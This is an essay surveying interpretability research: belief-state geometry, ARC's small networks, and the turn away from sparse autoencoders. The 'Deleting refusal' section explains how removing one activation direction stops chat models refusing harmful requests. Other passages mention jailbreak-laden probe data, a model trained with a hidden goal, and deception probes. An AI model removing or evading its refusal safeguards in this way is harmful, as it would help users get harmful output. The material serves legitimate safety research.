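The clearest law in this area describes how networks learn. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers are starting to build a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training. One of their examples is about the *sharpness* of the loss, which is its curvature in the direction where it curves most.

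Suppose the loss along that direction is ½sx², where s is the sharpness and x is the distance from the bottom. The slope is sx. Gradient descent, the basic training method, subtracts the slope times a step size η from x, so x becomes (1 − ηs)x. If s is greater than 2/η, each step lands on the other side of the bottom and further from it than the last. With a step size of 0.01, this happens when the sharpness is above 200.

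In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness usually climbs to about this limit, 2/η, and then hovers there while the loss continues to fall. This happened across different architectures and step sizes, and the formula has no fitted constants. Theorists later worked out that the sharpness hovers because overshooting steers the network towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. They still can't fully explain why it climbs in the first place in realistic networks.

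The law came before its explanation, as Balmer's did, and Simon and colleagues list many other cases from physics and chemistry, including the laws of Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm. This is good evidence against a strict rule that quantitative laws come late. They also caution, as Kuhn might have, that most measurements of a network don't follow any simple law, or don't seem to until somebody plots them against the right quantity. SAE exponents looked erratic when plotted against depth, but much less so against curvature.

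### How much a law can settle

A field doesn't need quantitative laws to finish exploring. Biologists established that living things consist of cells mostly through observation, and Faraday developed lasting concepts without equations. Simon and colleagues expect interpretability to become the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics its physics. If that is right, interpretability could mature with very few laws of its own, and the lack of them would not be a reason to keep exploring.

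A quantitative law that fits well is not enough reason to stop exploring. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) formula fitted well in 2024, but researchers were still working out in 2026 what its exponent and irreducible term depend on. Someone who stopped exploring because of the good fit would have done so before anyone had compared the layers.

A law is still useful evidence, particularly when its variables don't depend on a disputed concept. Researchers who think in terms of neurons, SAE latents or curved surfaces can all measure loss and width, so they have the same curve to explain. That gives them a reason to start building theories about the curve while they keep exploring what networks represent. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably predict scaling exponents in realistic settings from the data and architecture alone.

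The laws found so far describe totals and averages, much as the gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature without following individual molecules. That is enough for designing an engine, but a researcher who wants to know whether a model is lying needs to find one particular mechanism among many, and even an exact law for the average loss might not help.

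## Successful predictions as a criterion

On this proposal, a field is ready for theory-driven work when researchers can derive from a theory what an experiment will show, in enough detail that the result could prove them wrong. Unlike a law about averages, such a prediction can concern one mechanism in one network. One successful prediction isn't much evidence of readiness. Faraday predicted that a wire would circle a magnet and then explored for decades more. A prediction is also a good test only if its success or failure counts as evidence for or against the theory behind it. The DeepMind team's prediction about SAE probes was clear enough to fail, but the failure alone didn't reveal which assumption was wrong.

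### What has to exist before the test

*Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* (Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues, 2020) reports that when psychology journals began asking for hypotheses and analyses in advance, even highly motivated researchers often couldn't supply the numbers required. To justify a sample size, they had to state how large an effect they expected, and most fell back on a convention such as "a medium effect size" or on their software's default.

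Scheel and colleagues trace the problem to what the psychologist Paul Meehl called the derivation chain, all the premises that connect a theory to an observable result. If one premise is weak, a failed prediction is only weak evidence against the theory, because that premise may be at fault. They list what researchers need before a test is informative, and each item can be turned into a question about an interpretability experiment.

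| Needed before the test | Question for an interpretability experiment |
|---|---|
| Formed concepts | Would two teams agree on whether a new case counts as a "feature" or a "refusal"? |
| Valid measures | Does the probe or latent track that property, or something that usually accompanies it? |
| Known causal relations | If we change this part of the network, what should change in its output, and by how much? |
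| Boundary conditions | In which models, layers and kinds of text should the effect appear, and where should it be absent? |
| Auxiliary assumptions | What else has to be true for the test to work? |

One prediction was that probes built from SAE latents would generalize better than ordinary probes. It could have failed because the SAE never captured the relevant property, because the latents tracked something that merely correlated with it, or because readable classifiers aren't more robust. Only the last reason would count against the idea the team wanted to test.

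Scheel and colleagues advise researchers to strengthen the weakest link before they test anything. Their example is a research program on *kama muta*, the feeling of being moved or touched. Its researchers collected descriptions from many cultures and validated a questionnaire in 19 countries. They still couldn't properly test one of their main hypotheses, because they had no reliable way to produce the supposed cause, a sudden awareness of a close relationship. By contrast, interpretability researchers can easily manipulate causes, since they can set any activation to any value and run the network again, but they often don't know what the activations they manipulate represent.

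Repeating an experiment doesn't repair a loose link. Devezer and Buzbas point out in *Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate* that a replication can repeat the original's systematic error. In their earlier simulation of a scientific community, the simulated scientists sometimes reached 100% reproducibility without ever finding the true model. Devezer and Buzbas describe two ways to get an experiment whose repetition would be informative. The experimenter can use a precise theory to know which details matter or, lacking one, vary the conditions until only the indispensable ones are left, as Faraday did for induction when he changed the shape of the circuit, the direction of motion and the part that moved.

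Devezer and Buzbas call the result of such exploration a *minimum viable experiment*. In their example, a Roman gambler assumes that a fair game requires a Roman coin, tries coins from elsewhere, and finds that symmetry matters but material and weight do not. They regard both the theoretical and the exploratory route as ideals that nobody fully achieves. Interpretability research has made some progress on both, through belief-state geometry on the theoretical route and the refusal direction on the exploratory one.

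### A fractal predicted in advance

The theoretical case starts with computational mechanics, a theory that researchers first developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. It describes what an observer has to keep track of to predict a sequence of data as well as possible.

A hypothetical machine has three hidden states. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 each. Then it prints a letter. In state 1 it prints A with probability 0.85, and B or C with probability 0.075 each. In state 2 the most likely letter is B, and in state 3 it is C, with the same probabilities. This is a *hidden Markov process*, because the next state depends only on the current one and an observer sees only the letters.

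The observer's *belief state* is a list η of three probabilities, one for each hidden state. After a letter x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i moves to state j and prints x. The symbol **1** stands for a column of ones, so the denominator adds up the entries above it and makes the new probabilities sum to 1. For the letter A, each entry is the probability of the move multiplied by the probability that the new state prints an A:

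| | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 | 0.05 × 0.075 = 0.00375 | 0.05 × 0.075 = 0.00375 |
| From state 2 | 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425 | 0.9 × 0.075 = 0.0675 | 0.05 × 0.075 = 0.00375 |
| From state 3 | 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425 | 0.05 × 0.075 = 0.00375 | 0.9 × 0.075 = 0.0675 |

Suppose the observer starts with the uniform belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and sees an A. Multiplying gives (0.283, 0.025, 0.025), and dividing by the sum of these numbers, 0.333, gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next letter is B, the belief becomes (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). Seeing B and then A would have given (0.593, 0.355, 0.052), so the order of the letters matters.

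Since the three probabilities add up to 1, we can draw each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. An A moves every point into a smaller triangle near corner 1, with corners at (0.990, 0.005, 0.005), (0.374, 0.593, 0.033) and (0.374, 0.033, 0.593). B and C do the same near the other corners. After one letter the belief is in one of three smaller triangles, after two letters it is in one of nine still smaller ones, and so on. The beliefs after long sequences form a fractal, a shape made of distorted copies of itself, and the probabilities 0.9 and 0.85 determine its exact shape.

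In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted that this shape would appear inside a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Two sequences of letters that lead to different beliefs can have different likely continuations. A network that treats them as the same will therefore eventually predict worse, even if the probabilities for the next letter are the same after both. Training should push the network to distinguish them.

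They trained a transformer with four layers and 64-entry activations on letters from this process, then fitted a linear map from activations to beliefs. The mapped activations formed the predicted fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training and also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the fitted map sent all the points to the middle of the triangle.

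The argument implies that the network keeps the information, but the further step, that a linear map can recover it, was a guess. Someone had built a transformer by hand that solved another of their tasks perfectly without representing beliefs linearly.

The fractal is also weaker evidence than it looks. In this process, the probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 + 0.659η₁, where η₁ is the belief in state 1, and the probabilities of B and C have the same form. A plot of the next-letter probabilities would therefore show a smaller copy of the same fractal, so a network that represented only those probabilities would pass the test.

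Shai and colleagues' other process is more informative. It repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle begins can have 36 distinct beliefs, many of which imply the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between beliefs in the network matched the theoretical distances with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. For distances between next-bit predictions, the R² was only 0.31. The researchers found the match only when they combined the activations of all layers, which gives a linear map more inputs, so this part of the prediction was less strict.

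### How a network builds the shape

A theory of optimal prediction describes what a network should represent but not how the network computes it. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies attention, the operation a transformer uses to gather information from earlier tokens. Each *attention head* adds up contributions from earlier positions, with weights that can't be negative.

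If x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, the influence of a letter n steps back is proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ. For x = 0.05 this is 0.85ⁿ, which fades smoothly. For x = 0.4 it is (−0.2)ⁿ, which alternates in sign, because a machine that rarely stays in the same state has probably left the one it was just in. One head can't produce negative influence, but two heads can if they act in opposite directions. In the experiments, networks with a single head predicted worse and formed an incomplete version of the shape, and adding a second head fixed this.

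This is a better test than the fractal, because it concerns a mechanism, and a network with one head could easily have learned a different one. Exploration did help the theory, since Piotrowski and colleagues first noticed the fading weights in trained networks and then derived the other relationships from them. They also can't yet derive the later step in which the network transforms the sum into the final fractal.

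Shai and colleagues had noted that realistic data would have far more hidden states than activations have dimensions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), a follow-up, addresses this problem by considering hidden states made of independent parts. With ten parts of three values each, a joint belief can need about 59,000 dimensions, while ten separate beliefs need only 20. The paper predicts that networks represent the beliefs separately, each in its own set of directions at right angles to the rest. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to two agents that react to each other, and reports a separate belief geometry for each.

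### From toy networks to language models

These successes are open to the objection that they concern small networks trained on artificial data. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses the size of the networks, but still uses artificial data. The researchers gave six open language models, with no further training, prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief in the last ten positions with a different one, the models' predictions moved towards what the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect.

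These were large models that nobody had built for the task, but the data were still artificial. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could predict well and for which the beliefs form a distinctive shape, so the result may not hold for other processes.

Natural language is harder to test because nobody can write down its hidden states, so there is no shape to predict. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, therefore added a hidden state to ordinary-looking text. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight SAE directions at a time. A hidden variable set the direction, moving around a ring of the eight and staying on each for about 20 tokens. A small transformer trained on the text tracked the variable with an R² of 0.49. However, a control model reached 0.41 on the same documents, although it was trained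 on text in which the variable jumped between directions at random. Most of the tracking therefore didn't depend on having learned the ring's order. The network's arrangement of the eight states was clearer evidence. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring, the true one fitted this arrangement best, though the ring accounted for only 38% of the variation between the states.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for such shapes in a language model trained on ordinary text. Only one candidate had support from both prediction and intervention, so it remains open whether language models track the hidden states of natural language this way.

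### A correct prediction from the wrong mechanism

In many processes, the last few tokens nearly determine the belief, so a probe would find the fractal even in a model that stores only those tokens and never updates a belief. Shai and colleagues' network received at most ten tokens at a time, and they acknowledge that they didn't test whether it performs Bayesian updates.

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) conclude that language models do something like this. They compared 12 models with several standard algorithms on 75 processes, then looked inside one of the models. Its activations contained the ideal observer's belief. Among the practical algorithms they tested, though, editing the part of the activations that corresponded to a weighted combination of the last few tokens changed the output most. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, a probe could read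 the belief well, but replacing the whole activation failed to shift the predictions as it should have, so the model apparently didn't use the belief at that point.

Dai and colleagues' conclusion conflicts less than it seems to with that of Balcells and colleagues, who describe the models as approximating optimal Bayesian prediction. In Balcells and colleagues' experiments, the models typically predicted about as accurately as someone who uses only the last three to five letters. Inserting the ideal belief also steered the main model Dai and colleagues studied. Both results are consistent with a model that computes an approximate belief from recent letters. Piotrowski and colleagues describe one such mechanism, an attention head that adds up separate contributions from past letters.

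The successful prediction therefore supports a claim about what the activations contain, but it doesn't show which of the two procedures the model uses. To tell them apart, researchers need processes in which a letter from far back still matters. Dai and colleagues report that models fall short when longer-range evidence would help, which currently favors the short window.

### Deleting refusal

The exploratory route led to a prediction about ordinary chat models. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues computed a steering vector from harmful and harmless requests and proposed that this single direction controls whether a model refuses. If r is the direction, scaled to length 1, they could delete it from an activation x by replacing x with

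x − (x·r)r

After the deletion, the models they tested mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction instead made them refuse harmless ones.

The prediction could easily have been wrong, since refusal might have depended on dozens of directions. It also does well on several of the questions drawn from Scheel and colleagues, because people mostly agree on what a refusal is and the experiment tests the causal claim directly.

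No theory of refusal implied that deleting one direction would be enough to stop it. Researchers had seen other properties behave like directions and guessed that refusal would too. They couldn't derive which layer to use, how many refusals should remain, or in which models the deletion should fail. If the deletion had failed in some model, they could have tried another layer or two directions without giving up any belief about how networks work. In Devezer and Buzbas's terms, the next step is to vary the model, the language, the type of harm and the method of safety training to find out which of these the effect depends on.

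### 432 parameters

Good theories of neural networks should easily explain the smallest ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks, in January 2026 to show that current theories don't. Its networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters, the values set during training, whereas a large language model has billions. One family of these networks takes a list of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest.

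ARC judges an explanation of a network by whether researchers can use it to predict the network's accuracy, deducing the figure from the parameters without running the network on examples. The prediction has to be at least as accurate as an estimate made by running the network on random lists with the same amount of computation. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 random lists give an estimate with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points.

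ARC succeeded with a 10-parameter network that takes lists of two numbers. The difference between the network's two output scores has the form ax₀ − bx₁, with different positive values of a and b in each of six input regions. In four regions, these values guarantee the right answer. In the other two, a and b are equal to within about one part in 2,000, so the network errs only when the two numbers are almost equal. ARC deduced from this an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate.

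ARC also counts, in bits, how many facts must be checked to verify an explanation, because an explanation that needs too many only lists what the network does. This explanation takes about 40 bits, which is plausibly as many as had to be set correctly in training. ARC also used approximate symmetries to shorten its analysis of a 32-parameter network, and believes it more or less understands that network too.

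The network that is right 95.3% of the time has 432 parameters and reads ten numbers. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One holds the largest number before the latest, and another holds the amount by which the latest exceeds it. After the network reads 0.3, 1.2, 0.7 and 1.5, these neurons would hold about 1.2 and 0.3. ARC could extend this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections that nobody could match to the handmade design, and the small errors in each description add up. ARC ended up with a good account of one way to solve the problem, but no competitive estimate of how often the trained network is wrong. It made finding such an estimate a public challenge, which was still listed as open in ARC's post in June 2026.

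ARC's standard is demanding, and a researcher could correctly predict the effect of deleting a neuron without meeting it. But the standard exposes a gap that the belief-state experiments don't address. The theory behind those experiments describes a perfect predictor, and it works to the extent that training brings a network close to perfect prediction. In the 432-parameter network, the hard part is the 4.7% of cases where the network falls short. Safety researchers often care about such cases too, because a model that behaves well in nearly every conversation can still do serious harm in the rest.

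### Which parts of the field are ready

Belief-state research on small networks with known data meets the criterion. Its concepts have mathematical definitions, its measures have controls, and its predictions have been specific enough that experiments could have refuted them. Its unresolved dispute about mechanism is also a good sign, because further experiments could settle it. The study of training also meets the criterion, through the limit on sharpness and, less securely, scaling laws. Peng and colleagues' theory of common and rare features comes close, since its predictions held, but it assumes that a fixed list of features exists.

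Work on single directions in chat models, such as the refusal direction, meets only part of the criterion. Researchers can predict an intervention's effect, but they can't derive the prediction or its limits. They have good reason to keep exploring those limits and can use the direction in the meantime.

Researchers lack most of what they need to test predictions about the properties that matter most for safety, such as whether a model intends to deceive its user. They don't agree on what would count as an intention in a network, and they have few confirmed examples on which to check a measure. If a deception probe failed a test, they couldn't tell whether the theory, the probe or the examples were at fault.

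## Did disappointment cause the turn to downstream tasks?

Most of the researchers who turned to downstream tasks did not have theories that had survived tests. The best-documented case is Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs without a theory of how good an SAE had to be, got poor results, and then turned to downstream tasks. The team gives disappointment as one of its reasons. But researchers can be disappointed with a tool, with the goal they hoped it would serve, or with exploration as a way of working. If only the tool failed, the turn is weak evidence about whether the exploratory phase was over.

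### From the first dictionaries to the pivot

Interest in dictionary methods grew rapidly after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists seven new or revised SAE designs from 2024 alone. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In July 2024, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope*, an open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, which let outsiders study SAEs without the expense of training their own.

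The first negative result came in October 2024, from a study of unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). Negative results on steering and probing followed in early 2025. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team reported a failure of their own and announced that the team was deprioritising fundamental SAE research. They speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. Nine months later, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team also gave up its larger goal of completely reverse-engineering networks.

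### A test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues wanted a task that had an objective score, mattered to people outside interpretability, and might suit SAEs. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests with a *jailbreak*, text meant to trick the model into complying. They used this task to test the prediction that probes built from a few SAE latents would generalize better than ordinary "dense" probes. A dense probe uses the whole activation, so it has more room to learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

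The 4,046 training examples combined harmful and harmless requests from two public collections. Some had one of four jailbreaks added. Others had an instruction that made alarming text innocuous, such as a request to count its words. Another 3,850 examples, from different collections, tested whether the probes generalized beyond their training distribution. They used two new jailbreaks and two new innocuous instructions, one of which was to repeat the text in capitals.

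Smith and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and did well on new examples of the familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar data, which was the opposite of the prediction.

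The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so it trained them further on chat data. That closed only about half the gap. The team also trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. With the original Gemma Scope SAEs, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. So, for this property at least, the reconstruction error contained some of the missing information that a probe needed in order to generalize, although the model itself may not have used it.

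The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless examples seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. The cleaner data also helped the dense probe, so its near-perfect score is partly due to the SAEs.

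### The search for a task that SAEs win

A single task could easily be unsuited to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore collected 113 classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one statement implies another. They concentrated on four difficult regimes in which an ordinary probe might struggle and readable latents might help:

| Difficulty | What the researchers varied |
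|---|---|
| Little data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples |
| Unbalanced classes | One class made up 5% to 95% of the examples |
| Wrong labels | They flipped up to half of the training labels |
| Changed inputs | Eight test sets with, for example, translated text or altered names |

To measure what SAEs add to a practitioner's existing tools, the researchers chose whichever of five ordinary methods did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the options. This prevents the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test. With plentiful, balanced data, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. Including them gave no average benefit with little data or unbalanced classes either. In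 the other two regimes, the validation data couldn't reliably identify the best method, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe, and found that the SAE probe did worse.

For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase. The latent was closer to a detector for two English words than to the concept suggested by its description, "mentions of living rooms".

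The choice of baseline mattered as much as the choice of task. In 2024, an Anthropic team reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones when the team used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues first compared such probes with ordinary probes that used only the last token, and the SAE probes did better on 19.6% of datasets. That figure fell to 8.7% when they built a baseline that could also use the whole text.

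*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection. It took 500 concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, a choice that should have favoured the SAEs. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0.

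| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

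The SAEs did badly, but the last two rows suggest many of the descriptions were wrong. Choosing latents with labelled examples removed most of the gap in detection but didn't help with steering, where the linear probe did even worse than the SAEs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor automatic descriptions explain at least part of the result.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later worked on this weakness in *Steering LLMs?*. They used a supervised procedure to choose and label latents, which brought SAEs close to LoRA on the same benchmark. This improves on the 2025 result, but LoRA was well behind prompting in the original comparison, and much of the reason for using an SAE is that it doesn't need labelled examples.

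The results were closer for unlearning. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. Whenever a biology-related latent was active, they set it to a fixed negative value. In one case, they adjusted a latent for natural selection and adaptation while the model answered a question about bacteria in bats. Setting the latent to zero changed nothing, but at about −20 the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one with more than 99% confidence.

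To remove more knowledge, Farrell and colleagues had to change 10 or more SAE latents at once. This could match the knowledge removal of RMU, an existing method that retrains part of the model, but it did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects. The SAE method seemed to do less damage to the model's predictions on ordinary web text. RMU also had flaws. After RMU, one of the models chose option A on 62% of the questions, up from 25%, which looks more like a damaged ability to answer than like forgetting.

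### Had researchers improved the wrong thing?

Researchers had usually judged progress by how well SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs that improved on this also improved in other ways. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures, including unlearning and the separation of related concepts. In one separation test, an intervention should make the model place Paris in Japan but still output French as the language Parisians speak.

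Better reconstruction didn't reliably bring better results on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs but separated concepts much better, and their advantage grew with size. They were also less prone to *feature absorption*, in which a broad latent fails to activate on an arbitrary subset of the inputs it should cover. For example, a latent for words starting with S might be active on 95% of them and miss the rest because more specific latents activate instead. The usual loss encourages this because it is lower when one latent is active than when two are.

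So some of the effort in 2024 went into a target that could hide both progress and failure. But better-designed SAEs might still not have outperformed the baselines in the practical tests. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, on their probing tasks and found only a slight upward trend that could have been due to chance. Karvonen and colleagues also report that baselines beat SAEs on several tasks in their own benchmark.

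### How strong is the case against SAEs?

The argument for cutting back on SAE research is that the field had put too much work into it. If SAEs divide activations into the concepts a model uses, they should beat simple baselines on some task that matters, but in practice they rarely did.

The first premise is doubtful for any single task, because a task with labelled examples favours a dense probe even if the dictionary is perfect. Suppose an activation is x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ, where each aᵢ is the direction of a true concept and zᵢ is its strength. A dense probe with direction w then computes

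w·x = z₁(w·a₁) + z₂(w·a₂) + … + zₙ(w·aₙ)

A dense probe can therefore draw on every concept at once, each with its own weight, without anyone having to identify them. A probe with 20 latents can use only those 20. If harmful intent depends on 200 concepts, the dense probe may well perform better even if the SAE has no flaws. In hindsight, Smith and colleagues were no longer confident that even an optimal SAE should beat a dense probe on unfamiliar data, and Kantamneni and colleagues list the same possibility among their study's limitations.

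Smith and colleagues based their decision on more than one task, though. They found their own result disheartening, but not enough by itself to change course. They changed course because of failures at probing, steering and unlearning, combined with known defects in the latents. If SAEs were a big step forward, they argued, good uses shouldn't be so hard to find. This version of the premise is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on any particular task suiting SAEs. It does assume that researchers looked in the right places and that their failures were reasonably independent.

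These tests were less independent than the number of papers suggests. Members of the DeepMind team co-wrote the unlearning study, the probing study, *SAEBench* and the harmful-intent test. *AxBench* came from a separate group at Stanford, but like most of the other tests it used SAEs from Gemma Scope. A flaw specific to those SAEs could have affected nearly all the tests. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this worry somewhat by repeating their core results on a Llama model with SAEs from another group.

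The choice of tasks is a more serious problem for the second premise. Researchers who probe for harmful intent or steer towards a given concept already know what they are looking for, so they can collect examples of it. SAEs don't need examples, which should matter most when nobody knows what to look for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* credits SAEs and related methods with several discoveries of this kind. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers had to find it. SAEs helped them, though the post notes that their data set included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a good text search could have found some of the evidence.

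Simple methods can make discoveries too. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the SAE latent that best separated the two responded mainly to full stops. The data set was flawed, because the AI texts usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. But an ordinary probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, was also most active on punctuation, so they could have found the flaw that way. SAEs still have an advantage, because a probe mixes everything useful for the task into one direction, whereas an SAE gives separate latents to examine. A flaw that was only the third most useful clue might never show up in the probe's top examples.

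Outside discovery, SAEs have had few successes, and most are narrow. They beat baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text, but Smith and colleagues point out that this concept is simple and probably easy for SAEs to find. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also mentions a study in which SAEs made better detectors of personal information, though they did worse on English-only data. The second premise therefore holds well for concepts that people can already name and label, but it is much less certain for discovery.

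Even if both premises are true, whether the field over-invested depends on what its researchers could have done instead. In 2024, they hoped SAEs would make nearly everything else in interpretability easier, and even a small chance of that could justify a lot of work. Once that hope faded, researchers had to weigh SAEs against other tools. Smith and colleagues explicitly rejected the stronger conclusion that SAEs were useless or that nobody should work on them.

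### SAEs after the pivot

The DeepMind team soon demonstrated this distinction in practice. In December 2025, the same month as its pragmatic manifesto, it published a new set of interpretability tools for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The set has SAEs for every layer, along with *transcoders*, which imitate the computation a part of the network performs instead of just rebuilding its activations. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total.

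Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental research on SAEs remains a low priority and presents the release as a tool for other people. This helps explain why the team put so much effort into a method it had lost faith in, since a team can stop trying to perfect SAEs and still release the ones it knows how to build. Some of the exploratory work on SAE design was evidently worth keeping, because the new SAEs also used a version of Matryoshka training and a penalty against latents that are active too often, which Smith and colleagues had tested for their March post.

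Elsewhere, SAE research continued through 2026, partly to fix the method's shortcomings. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) returns to unlearning, using SAEs trained on contrasts between data sets. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) looks for more consistent concepts through sparse coding, which searches for the best few dictionary entries for each activation instead of having a trained encoder choose them in one step. The DeepMind team had tried this in 2024, keeping an SAE's dictionary but not its encoder. Researchers are also less sure how to evaluate SAEs, which is the subject of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). A result in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* gives some reason for doubt. On SAEBench's unlearning measure, one SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.024, while the reference SAE, trained on 100 times as much data, scored 0.006. Both scores are close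 to zero, and the difference looks more like noise than a benefit of less training.

By late 2026, SAEs had become an ordinary tool with competitors. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse latents, offers Gemma Scope 2 on its *gemma-3-12b* page alongside newer methods such as natural language autoencoders. Some researchers, including some at Goodfire and Anthropic, had gone back to studying neurons. SAEs were no longer as central as they had been in 2024, but researchers don't seem to have abandoned them.

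### The larger aim without SAEs

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had led the 2024 study of how SAE error falls with size, argued in December 2025 that SAEs were not the only route to a complete account of a network. If they were, their failures would be a strong reason not to attempt one. His essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, replied to the pragmatic turn within days, and he said he spoke only for himself.

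Gao's main evidence was OpenAI's work on *weight-sparse transformers*. Researchers train these networks from scratch with most of the weights (the strengths of the connections between parts) fixed at zero, whereas an SAE describes an existing network. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so people can trace a behaviour to the small set of parts responsible for it, called a *circuit*.

He compared the results with a well-known 2022 circuit for how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". That circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left other parts of the network unexplained. In a weight-sparse transformer, about half a dozen channels and neurons can account for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. To check such a circuit, the OpenAI researchers replaced everything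 outside it with average values and confirmed that the network still performed the task. They averaged over all kinds of training text, which is a somewhat harder test than averaging only over sentences like the ones under study.

The comparison is between different networks, as Gao conceded. OpenAI's researchers trained their network to have simple circuits, but GPT-2 wasn't trained that way, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2's circuit is simple. Gao guessed that researchers could extend the method to existing models, perhaps by linking a sparse network to a small part of an ordinary one. He also reported that randomly chosen neurons and connections were much harder to understand than those in the selected circuits. His nearer-term goal was a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, which dates from 2018. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had already objected that there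 was no sign of such networks becoming cheap enough for leading models.

Gao also denied that ambitious work lacks feedback. One demanding test is to replace a model's activations with values predicted from a written explanation of each feature, and see whether the model still works. He wrote that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. This supports both sides, because the strongest tests leave plenty of room to measure progress, but years of work have not yet produced any measurable progress on them.

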